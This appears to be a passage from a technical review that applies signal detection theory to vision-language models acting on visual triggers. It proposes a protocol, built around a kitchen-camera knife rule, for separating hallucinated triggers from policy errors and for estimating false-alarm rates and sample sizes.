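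Zhou's results with the building model suggest that a low criterion can produce perception errors as well as policy errors, so a perception error doesn't necessarily mean that d′ is low. When Zhou steered the model only while it wrote the damage report, the hit rate rose 94.4% as much as it did with steering throughout. Steering it only while it chose the label gave 5.6% of the effect, so most of the shift happened while the model was describing the photographs. Similarly, a model that needs little evidence to report a knife could write "I see a knife" about a spoon. This would be a hallucinated trigger caused by readiness to report knives, not by an inability to tell them from spoons.

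Steering had a mixed effect on how alarming the damage reports were. Their average severity rose whether Zhou added or subtracted the fear direction, but subtracting it also removed every red label.

### Whether the criterion can move alone

If sensitivity and criterion are separate properties, it should be possible to change one without the other. The most detailed evidence comes from text-only models, so it may not carry over to VLMs.

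Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied how 44 open language models decide whether to act. They begin with two models that had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to call an external tool. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The first model should call the tool more often and the second less often, but their accuracy scores don't show this.

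Their own test, FLIPACT, describes a situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A humidifier helps in a very dry room and does harm in a dangerously wet one. Each situation has a whole number v for how far it is from normal, and each tool changes that number by m. The evidence for acting is

E = |v| − |v + m|

For a very dry room, v = −2. A humidifier with m = 2 gives E = 2 − 0 = 2, so the right answer is "yes". An industrial dehumidifier with m = −3 gives E = 2 − 5 = −3, so the right answer is "no". Dong and colleagues then fit an S-shaped curve to each model's answers:

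P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(E − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, because a steep curve means the model's answers depend strongly on the evidence. The criterion is τ, the amount of evidence at which the curve crosses 50%. Unlike c, τ has the same zero point for every model.

Dong and colleagues could estimate the criterion well for 21 models answering without written reasoning, and 18 of them were too reluctant to say "yes". For some models, this was partly a preference for the word "no". The researchers checked for this by also asking 16 models "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that one should act. The preference explained nearly all of the apparent reluctance in 4 models, but the other 12 remained reluctant without it. A criterion measured with yes/no questions may therefore be a poor guide to how readily a model would stop a robot. Even between the two tests, a model's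 τ on FLIPACT had almost no correlation with its c on the tool-calling test.

Dong and colleagues also steered five models towards acting. Mistral-Small-24B called the tool on 55% of examples, up from 37%, and its c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy changed by at most four points in any model. But they chose each model's steering strength from settings that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, so d′ stayed stable partly because of this selection.

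A second experiment gives better evidence. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, then tested them without steering on new questions. All four became more ready to act, and none showed a significant change in sensitivity. The data ruled out a change in slope larger than 0.12 for two of the models, but not for the other two.

They also measured the models' AUC on other benchmarks. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen example where the model should act gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example where it shouldn't. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and it hardly changed. Accuracy rose on benchmarks where a model had initially acted too rarely, and generally fell or stayed about the same where it had acted too often. Training on the correct answers instead increased sensitivity on FLIPACT and raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but it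 also moved the criterion, and the gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other benchmarks.

Changes to a prompt have less consistent effects. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), a prompt that encouraged caution barely moved the criterion of text models answering factual questions, but it made them refuse 8% to 11% of questions and slightly reduced their sensitivity. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), text models judged whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Telling them that 80% of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20%, moved the criterion c by 1.19 on average and sensitivity d′ by 0.14, with no consistent direction in d′. Swapping the order of the two possible answers moved c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16. The criterion can therefore move with little change in d′, and a small change in d′ after rewording a prompt is weak evidence that a model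 has become better or worse at telling two things apart.

### When the two spreads differ

The formulas for d′ and c assume the two distributions have the same spread. Cacioli tested this on three text models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 168,000 answers to factual questions. The "signal" was a correct answer, and the evidence was the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its answer. If the spreads are equal, plotting z(H) against z(F) for many thresholds gives a line with a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions and as low as 0.52, so the evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones.

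Suppose, for example, that the evidence for trigger-absent images has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the evidence for trigger-present images has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.67. This gives a slope of 0.6.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.2% | 2.3% | 1.70 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 81.6% | 50.0% | 0.90 | −0.45 |

Only the threshold changed, but d′ fell by almost half. Something similar may have happened with the damaged buildings, where lowering the threshold on unchanged probabilities reduced d′ from 1.52 to 0.53. Chance could also explain part of that drop, because the test included so few buildings.

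A measure called d_a allows for unequal spreads. With s as the slope of the line,

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s z(F)]

This gives 1.09 for both rows. (Cacioli's version multiplies z(H) by s instead, which is correct if s is the inverse of the slope.) Calculating d_a requires hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds, so the experimenter needs a graded score from the model, such as its probability of answering "yes". AUC also needs a graded score but doesn't assume bell-shaped distributions. Its weakness is that it covers every threshold, including ones that would set off an alarm on half of all frames.

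Cacioli's result shows that equal spreads can't be taken for granted, but it doesn't show that evidence about visual triggers has unequal spreads, because a correct answer to a trivia question is very different from a knife in an image. Large differences in c, like the one between the two POPE models, would probably remain under a more careful analysis, but small differences in d′ between models with very different criteria might disappear.

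Cacioli also found that raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, moved the criterion and increased AUC by 0.07 to 0.15, although the models gave fewer correct answers. Temperature changed the answers as well as the scores attached to them, so it does not adjust the criterion alone.

### Rare triggers and the cost of errors

As the POPE example showed, most alarms are false when the trigger is rare, and even a very sensitive model has this problem. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 frames show the trigger, and that the model has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%:

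- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- Share of alarms that are true: 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) = 8.7%

This model has a d′ of 3.97, far higher than any in the first table. It still gives more than ten false alarms for every true alarm, because frames without the trigger outnumber frames with it by 999 to 1.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms. If the equal-spread model holds and d′ stays at 3.97, a false-alarm rate of 0.08% would come with a hit rate of about 79%. Half of the alarms would then be true, but the model would miss about one in five triggers instead of one in twenty. These figures depend on the tails of the two distributions, where the bell-curve assumption is least reliable, so an operator should measure the rates instead of calculating them from d′.

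Whether the stricter threshold is better depends on the cost of each error. Let β be how many times more likely the evidence at the threshold is when the trigger is present than when it is absent. With equal spreads, β = exp(d′ × c). The threshold with the lowest expected cost has

β = (trigger-absent frames / trigger-present frames) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The original threshold in the example has a β of about 3.9. It is the best choice if a miss is about 260 times as bad as a false alarm, since 999 / 3.9 is about 260. An operator might accept that ratio when a false alarm means a glance at a screen, but not when it sends armed police to a school.

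The same formula measures the building model's bias against calling a building unsafe. Its β was exp(1.52 × 1.35), or about 7.8, and the test contained 28 buildings that were not unsafe and 37 that were. The model's threshold would therefore have been optimal only if wrongly calling a building unsafe were about ten times as bad as missing an unsafe one. This ratio is rough because it depends on the correction for zero false alarms. After steering, the implied ratio was close to one.

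An operator could also tell a model how rare the trigger is, but the model may adjust too little or too much, as Laubrock's text models did. When the stated share of AI-written texts rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge's log-odds for "AI" should rise by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, moved by only 0.18 to 1.40. After that training, five of the six moved by 3.67 to 10.93. The size of the shift also depended on how the prompt worded the share.

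### Setting a threshold by a false-alarm budget

An operator can set the threshold according to how many false alarms people will tolerate, instead of estimating the harm each kind of error does. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *PROVIA* for a system that watches video from a head-mounted camera and warns people when they make a mistake in a task such as cooking. PROVIA is a specialised video model, not a VLM, but the procedure would work for any system that produces a graded score.

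After each step of the task, PROVIA compares the odds of a mistake before and after seeing the step. The ratio of the new odds to the old ones, ξ, is above 1 if the video made a mistake more likely. A running score then accumulates the evidence:

new score = (1 + old score) × ξ

Starting from 0, ratios of 2, 3 and 0.5 give scores of 2, 9 and 5. The system raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, then resets the score to 0. Several mildly suspicious steps can therefore set off an alarm that none would have caused alone.

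Wen and colleagues set the threshold in three steps:

1. They choose a budget of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 false alarm per minute of correct work.
2. They run the system on validation videos, which are separate from the test videos. Among the thresholds that stay within the budget, they pick the one that catches the most mistakes.
3. They fix that threshold and run the system on the test videos.

They also tested three simple rules that don't use the video. The rules score each step by its position in the sequence, the time elapsed, or how often people made mistakes at that point in the training data. The table shows the percentage of mistakes caught at each budget, with results for whichever simple rule did best.

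| | 0.1 per minute | 0.5 per minute | 1 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking: PROVIA | 15.4 | 60.0 | 83.9 |
| Cooking: best simple rule | 10.2 | 53.2 | 82.6 |
| Mixed tasks: PROVIA | 3.4 | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| Mixed tasks: best simple rule | 1.8 | 5.8 | 13.9 |
| Assembly: PROVIA | 9.8 | 39.2 | 66.7 |
| Assembly: best simple rule | 29.4 | 58.8 | 88.2 |

On the cooking videos, PROVIA caught 83.9% of mistakes at the loosest budget, only slightly more than the 82.6% caught by a rule that doesn't use the video. Almost a third of the cooking steps contained mistakes, so frequent alarms would catch many of them by chance. On the assembly videos, the simple rules did better than PROVIA at every budget. The validation set for that task contained only four mistakes, very few for setting a threshold.

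A threshold that meets a limit on false alarms in the validation videos may not meet it on test videos. With the threshold set for 0.1 false alarms per minute, PROVIA produced 0.075 per minute on the cooking test, 0.093 on the mixed tasks and 0.126 on assembly.

The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on the job. A rate of 0.1 per minute is six false alarms an hour, which a cook might tolerate for the length of a recipe. A camera running all day at that rate would produce 144. Even one false alarm a day is a lot if the trigger occurs once a year.

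Strict limits on false alarms take a long time to check. If false alarms occurred independently at an average of one a day, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none for three days. An operator who wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below one a day therefore needs about three days of trigger-free video with no false alarms. For a limit of one a month, it would take about three months, and longer if false alarms come in clusters.

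## How to test whether an activation is real

A false-alarm rate shows how often a behaviour fires without its trigger, but not why. To find out why, a tester needs several kinds of image, a separate record of what the model judged each image to show, and an experiment that changes that judgement. Researchers have used most of these methods, usually one or two at a time. None of the studies described here combines them all, so the full protocol is a proposal. The table at the end shows which parts have a published precedent and which are new.

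The running example is a model that watches a kitchen camera under the rule "If a knife is in view, output STOP."

### Defining the trigger and the action

The tester first writes down what counts as a knife. The definition has to cover borderline cases such as butter knives, a knife printed on a cereal box, and a handle sticking out of a knife block. The model's rule should include the same definition. Otherwise, some apparent false alarms will be disagreements about what "knife" means.

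A program should then detect the action itself, here the command STOP, because the word "knife" can also appear in a denial. It should put replies it can't read in a separate category, because counting them as "did not fire" would make a model look more restrained than it is. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested models that choose actions from road images, and 28.2% of Kimi K2.6's replies were unreadable.

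### Choosing the inputs

Each set of inputs removes one possible confusion.

| Input | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Knife present | The model has few false alarms only because it hardly ever fires |
| Ordinary kitchens without a knife | The model has many hits only because it fires at everything |
| Matched pairs, the same scene with and without the knife | The model reacts to a difference in lighting, room or camera |
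| Near-misses, such as a spatula or a ruler | The model reacts to any object of the same general kind |
| Knife expected but absent, such as half-chopped onions on a board | The model reacts to the setting |
| Blank image, and no image at all | The model fires without visual evidence |
| The same images with the rule removed | The model outputs STOP for reasons unrelated to the rule |

The tester can estimate the false-alarm rate in use only from the ordinary images, so these should come from the camera that the model will be used with. The other trigger-absent sets are deliberately difficult, and the tester should report results for each one separately, because an average would depend mostly on how many images of each kind the tester collected.

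The near-miss rate is the neighbour leakage rate from the work on trained triggers. The runs with the rule removed seem to have no close precedent for visual triggers. If the model outputs STOP on 6% of knife-free images with the rule and 4% without it, the rule accounts for only about two percentage points of that 6%. Replacing the rule with one of similar length about an object that never appears would keep the prompt's format the same. A behaviour learned in training has no written rule to remove, but the tester can run the version of the model from before the trigger training.

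### Making matched pairs

Hallucination researchers have used matched pairs before. According to *CFCamo* (2026), a study of camouflaged objects, the benchmark BEAF compares a model's answers before and after an object is removed, while HalluSegBench replaces one object with another. Zhou's near and far construction scenes are also matched pairs.

A pair has four possible results: the model fires on both images, on neither, only on the one with the trigger, or only on the one without it. A model that always fires gets half of the individual images right but none of the pairs.

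If the model also gives a graded score, comparing the scores within each pair can reveal information that is missing from its answers. InternVL3.5 answered HAZARD for all of Zhou's images, but it gave the near version a higher hazard score than the far version in 73% of pairs. A model that ignored distance would do so in about 50%, so InternVL3.5 had some information about distance.

Zhou also used the scenes without a worker to measure what raised the score. If m is the model's score for HAZARD over SAFE, then for each scene

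C = m(worker far) − m(no worker)

R = m(worker near) − m(worker far)

The average effect of adding a worker at a safe distance was 2.4 times the average effect of moving that worker into danger for Qwen2.5-VL, and 3.2 times for InternVL3.5. In a kitchen scene, a tester could compare the effect of adding a chopping board with the effect of then adding a knife.

Editing an image can itself change a model's answer. *What Do They See?* (2026) fills the gap left by a removed object with realistic background, because the model might react to something as unusual as a black patch. Realistic filling also leaves traces, so *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measured their effect by having the same editor redraw 500 images without removing anything.

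| Answers from Qwen3.5-9B that changed | Redrawn only | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, explanation afterwards | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Reasoning first, answer afterwards | 8.0% | 13.8% |

Removing the object had a real effect, but without the redraw-only control, a tester could have greatly overestimated how many answers it changed. When the model reasoned before answering, redrawing alone changed more than half as many answers as removal did.

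The choice of image editor might also affect the result. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) rebuilt all its edited images with a different type of image generator and found that its main results held. For a fixed kitchen camera, the tester can avoid editing by photographing the room with and without the knife.

The original and edited images should go in separate conversations. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that showing them side by side could make models worse at judging whether an object was there. Including the original may have strengthened the models' expectation of the object.

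### Absent objects that the scene suggests

*MissingBench-Verified* shows why ordinary trigger-free images are not enough. The ten main models it tested answered correctly for 93% to 98% of the original photographs, where the part in question was visible. After the researchers removed that part, the same models correctly reported it missing in only 44% to 75% of cases. The test has 118 images and uses extreme examples, such as an aeroplane without engines. A chopping board without a knife is much less strange, so the error rate in a kitchen may be lower.

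A model can also give a correct report for the wrong reason. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removed one object from each of its photographs to find cases where a model could still report the object from the surroundings alone. If a model reports a knife just as often after the knife is removed, its correct reports on the original images are poor evidence that it saw the knife.

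### Blank and missing images

Testing a model with a blank image is different from testing it with no image. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control*, the small model SmolVLM chose the same action on 90.3% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but on only 9.7% when there was no image. The model's choices depended much more on whether it had an image than on what the image showed. A tester who only removed the image would have wrongly concluded that the content mattered more.

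*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used two further substitutes for an X-ray: random noise with roughly the brightness and contrast of a real X-ray, and a photograph of a cat. The noise resembles the output of a failed camera, while the cat photograph tests whether the model detects that it has received the wrong kind of picture.

Answers to these inputs need more than two categories. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* sorts answers given without an image into substantive answers, explicit refusals and empty replies. For the kitchen camera, STOP would be a false alarm, unless the operator wants the system to stop when the camera fails. "No image received" would be correct, and a confident "no knife" would be a false all-clear.

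The missing-image test also checks hits. He, Ju and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* that a response can satisfy an instruction even when the model never received the image. Their benchmark therefore compares each model's output with and without the image. If the kitchen model outputs STOP as often with no image as with a knife in view, its hits may not depend on the knife.

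The text of the prompt must not give away whether the picture contains a knife. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, had people label test questions as answerable from the image alone, the text alone, either one, or only both together. A tester could similarly show someone the prompts without the pictures. If that person can guess which pictures contain a knife, the model may be able to as well.

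### Checking the labels by hand

Zhou's pairs show how much an automatic pipeline can get wrong. It produced 500 pairs, and Zhou checked each one by eye against seven criteria, such as whether the worker was fully visible and whether the far position was plausibly safe. Only 80 passed. In 315 of the 420 rejected pairs, the worker was too small to identify. Zhou remade most of those with a larger worker, and 271 of the new pairs passed. (The study gives a final total of 355 pairs, although 80 and 271 add up to 351.)

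Candidate pairs still need a manual check after automatic filtering. *Counterfactual Tests* kept only 35.5% and 41.1% of its candidate pairs from two datasets, but about one in eight of the 141 examples checked by hand still had a faulty edit or description.

Label errors limit how low a false-alarm rate a test can measure. If 2% of the "knife-free" images contain a knife that the labelers missed, a perfect model will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 2%. Two people should therefore label every image without seeing the model's answers, and set aside any on which they disagree. In a study by He and colleagues, two annotators independently checked the same 400 samples of the training data, including the model-written responses, with a reported agreement score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

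The tester should recheck both the images that set off a false alarm and a random sample of those that set off no alarm, because corrections to the first group can only lower the false-alarm rate.

### Recording the judgement and the action

With the images ready, the tester runs each one in four ways:

1. **Action.** Show the model the image and the rule exactly as in normal use, and record whether it outputs STOP. Don't add any questions.
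2. **Judgement in a fresh context.** Start a new conversation with the same image but no rule and no history. Ask whether the full written condition is met.
3. **Judgement in the task context.** Keep the rule and the history, but ask for the judgement instead of the action.
4. **Repeats.** Run identical inputs several times to see how often the result changes by itself.

Repeating the test matters because some models are very inconsistent. In the test with road images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave inconsistent answers on 2.1% of identical frames, and Kimi K3 on 79.2%. For a model like Kimi K3, a mismatch between judgement and action could easily be due to chance.

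When the fresh-context answer is "yes" and there is no knife, follow-up questions can help distinguish misrecognition from invention. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) used the model's description to work out where a supposed object should be, then asked what was near a landmark there. If the model says the knife is beside the kettle, but the object there is a spoon, the model has probably mistaken the spoon for a knife.

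*VLAN* provides a precedent for comparing the two records. Its full results for Llama-3.2-11B on the navigation task were:

| | Movement succeeded | Movement failed |
|---|---|---|
| Named the obstacle correctly | 4.5% | 16.7% |
| Named it incorrectly | 20.1% | 58.7% |

The model succeeded in 21% of the runs in which it named the obstacle correctly (4.5 / 21.2) and 26% of those in which it didn't (20.1 / 78.8). Correct naming was not associated with better movement. One reason may be that a robot has to go around a chair even if it calls it a table. Correct naming matters much more for a rule about knives.

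### The verification probe in MM-SystemOneBias

The closest precedent for the fresh-context question comes from November 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SystemOneBias*, tested eight "System One" decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and give a probability for each, along with five general-purpose VLMs. (This is a different team from those behind POPE and *Seeing or Knowing?*.)

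One experiment used prompts that included a false description of the image. For example, a model had to say whether a piece of wood was defective. The prompt described two drilled-looking holes in the wood, but the image showed none. If the model answered "defective", it might have misjudged the image or followed the false description.

To tell these apart, Li and colleagues took 456 cases from six kinds of task, including factory inspection, document sorting and judging whether a robot had succeeded. In a separate query, they asked "Is the following statement true of the images?" followed by the false description. They also reran the original task with an instruction to rely on the images instead of the added claim. The table shows averages for all 13 models.

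| Answer to the separate question | Errors on the task | Errors when told to rely on the images |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the false description | 27.6% | 19.7% |
| Accepted it | 59.3% | 58.5% |
| All cases | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The models rejected the false description in 85.3% of cases. They made errors on the task more than twice as often when they accepted it, but they accepted it so rarely that most errors came from the other cases. The identity from the first section gives the approximate split:

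0.853 × 27.6% + 0.147 × 59.3% = 23.5% + 8.7% = 32.2%

(The published total differs slightly because it averages over models and task types.) About 73% of the task errors therefore occurred when the model had correctly rejected the description.

Instructing the model to rely on the images reduced errors by eight points where it had rejected the description and by less than one point where it had accepted it. This supports the split, because the instruction should help only if the model reads the image correctly.

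Some of the 27.6% would have been wrong even without the false text, and Li and colleagues don't give the error rate without it for the 456 cases. Across all their cases from the same six kinds of task, the false text lowered accuracy by an average of 19 points, so it probably caused a good part of the error.

The correct answer to the probe was always "no", so a model that said "no" to everything would have scored perfectly. A test for triggers should also ask the question about images that contain a knife, to measure the question's own hit rate and false-alarm rate.

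### Objections to asking the model

**The question may suggest the trigger.** HalluScope showed that even a plain question can lead a model to report an absent object that fits the scene. Asking about a knife could therefore cause the hallucination the tester wants to measure.

The tester can first ask the model to list the visible objects, without naming any. This is only a partial check, since the model may leave out small objects it has detected. The tester can also ask about a decoy, such as a vegetable peeler, which is as likely as a knife to be in a kitchen, is also absent from the image, and is not mentioned in any rule. If the model reports absent peelers as often as absent knives, the question or the setting may be causing both errors.

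A leading question pushes the model towards "yes", so it mostly makes policy errors look like perception errors. If the model answers "no" anyway and still outputs STOP, that is stronger evidence of a policy error. This reasoning fails if the model tends to answer "no", which should be visible in its answers on the images with knives.

When asked about an image in a fresh conversation, a model may judge it differently than it did while acting, because the missing rule or history might have affected how it read the image. *Where It Breaks* (2026), a study of a model playing Pac-Man, found that measured perception depended on the setting. It recommends checking perception with the actual prompt and output format before attributing a failure to the policy.

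This is why the protocol includes the question in both contexts. If the model outputs "no knife" in the fresh conversation but "knife" in the task context, something in the task probably caused it to misclassify the image. This would still be a perception error, although a better camera might not fix it. Asking during the task can also change the model's action, so the tester should check that the model fires about as often with the question as without it.

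A system's judgement is easier to record when a separate model handles perception. *StopWatch* (2026) describes a robot that searches for objects this way. For each failed search, the researchers looked up what the perception model had reported when the robot stopped or ran out of time near its goal. Three kinds of perception error, including reports of a goal that was not in view, accounted for 69% of failures. A single VLM produces no such report unless it writes down its observations. Even two matching answers can't prove what such a model computed when it acted, so the results should always state how the tester measured the judgement.

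**A stated reason may be a rationalisation.** A model that writes "I see a knife, so I will stop" may have stopped for another reason. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, studied driving models that write a reason and then plan a path. In 155 scenes where Alpamayo-1.5 said it would move left or right, its path ended on the stated side in 71, which is about chance. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes. Part of Alpamayo's mismatch may come from the measure, because a car that edges right on a road bending left can still end up to the left of where it started.

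Other work suggests that stated reasons carry limited information. *Counterfactual Tests* removed an object from each image and measured the correlation between how far the answer shifted and whether the explanation mentioned the object. The correlation averaged 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other when models reasoned before answering, and 0.30 and 0.26 when they wrote the explanation after the answer.

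The best way to test a model's stated reason is to change it and see whether the model's behavior changes. Manalu and colleagues edited the model's reason before it planned its path. They also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning, in case any change of wording moved the path. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved its path more than the paraphrase did, so the stated reason had some influence. But the extra movement was only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, so the images had much more.

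### A worked example

In an invented example, a tester runs the kitchen model on 200 images that contain no knife and asks about each one in a fresh context.

| | Outputs STOP | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged a knife present | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| Judged no knife present | 9 | 167 | 176 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The false-alarm rate is 30 / 200 = 15%. The model judges a knife present in 12% of the images and fires on 87.5% of those. It fires on 5.1% of the rest. The identity divides the rate between the two routes:

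P(fire) = 0.12 × 0.875 + 0.88 × 0.051 = 0.105 + 0.045 = 0.15

On this measure, 21 of the 30 false alarms (70%) are perception errors, in which the model hallucinated the trigger. The other 9 (30%) are policy errors. If the model stopped hallucinating knives and raised false alarms on those 24 images at the same rate as on the others, the total would fall from 30 to about 10.

The tester can use the remaining runs to divide the 9 policy errors further. Suppose the model still outputs STOP on 4 of those images after the tester removes the knife rule. Those four errors probably have nothing to do with knives, so rewriting the rule would not fix them.

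### From association to cause

The model in the example is 17 times as likely to output STOP when it judges that a knife is present. This strong association doesn't prove that the judgement causes the alarms. A shiny spoon might lead the model to answer "yes" when asked if there is a knife and, through a separate process, to output STOP. In that case, correcting the judgement would not prevent the alarm.

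To test whether the spoon helped to cause the alarm, the tester covers the spoon in one version of the image and an area of the same size elsewhere in a control version. If the alarm stops only when the spoon is covered, the spoon helped to cause it. But this test can't show that the judgement led to the action, because covering the spoon removes its effect on both.

To test the judgement itself, the tester has to change it while keeping the image the same. If the model writes its observation before acting, the tester can replace "I see a knife" with "I see no knife", as suggested earlier for the *BEAT* robot. A control run uses "There is a knife in view" instead, which changes the words but not the meaning. If the alarm stops only when the meaning changes, the written judgement was one of its causes. If the model writes nothing before acting, the tester would have to change its internal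 activations.

A policy error calls for a different intervention, one that changes how the model decides without giving it a better view. *Seeing is not Enough* tested this on questions that could refer to several objects in an image. When the researchers only marked the objects, four of the five models still committed to a single answer in 90% to 100% of ambiguous cases. When the prompt also told those models to inspect the candidates, judge whether the answer was unique and then decide, the figure fell to between 8% and 12%. The marks were the same in both conditions, so the drop came from the added instructions.

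In the kitchen case, the tester could require the model to write "knife: yes" or "knife: no" and to output STOP only after a "yes". If this removed most of the 9 policy errors without adding misses, it would support attributing those errors to policy. It might instead turn some of the policy errors into perception errors, if the model began to write "yes" to justify stopping.

### How many images are enough

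A test with no false alarms in 100 trials can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a false-alarm rate of almost 3%. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 2.95%. At that rate, a model that checks a camera once a second would raise more than 100 false alarms an hour.

If n trials produce no false alarms, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing at this confidence level that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. One false alarm in 100 trials raises the upper limit to about 4.7%.

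For other results, the tester can use the Wilson interval, as Zhou did. If p is now the observed share and n the number of trials, the 95% interval is

[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] / (1 + 3.84/n)

Applied to the invented example, it gives:

| | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 30 of 200 | 15.0% | 10.7% to 20.6% |
| Fires when it judges a knife present | 21 of 24 | 87.5% | 69.0% to 95.7% |
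| Fires when it judges no knife present | 9 of 176 | 5.1% | 2.7% to 9.4% |
| False alarms that are perception errors | 21 of 30 | 70.0% | 52.1% to 83.3% |

Two hundred images are enough to show that the model fires much more often when it classifies a knife as present. They give only a rough estimate of how the false alarms divide, because it is based on 30 cases.

These calculations assume independent trials. A hundred frames from one quiet evening may be little better than a few photographs. If each scene supplies k images, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same scene, the effective sample size is roughly

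n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If a test set has ten images from each of ten kitchens, and the correlation between images from the same kitchen is 0.5, the 100 images give about as much information as 18 independent ones. Even with zero false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as roughly 15%. Photographing more kitchens would help much more than taking more images in each.

### What to report

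| Report | Precedent |
|---|---|
| The written definition of the trigger, and how many images failed the manual check | Zhou |
| Hit rate and false-alarm rate for each set of images, with counts and intervals, so that readers can calculate d′ and c | Zhou, for some of the sets |
| Results for matched pairs, and for images redrawn without a change | Zhou; *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* |
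| Results for blank and missing images, separately, and disagreement on identical inputs | *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* |
| How often the behaviour fires with the rule removed | New |
| The fresh-context question, word for word, and its error rate on false statements | Li and colleagues |
| The same question's hit rate on trigger-present images, and its results for decoys | New as part of this probe |
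| Judgement against action on trigger-absent images | *VLAN*, for navigation; new for triggers |
| The effect of changing the judgement while keeping the image the same | Manalu and colleagues, for driving; new for triggers |
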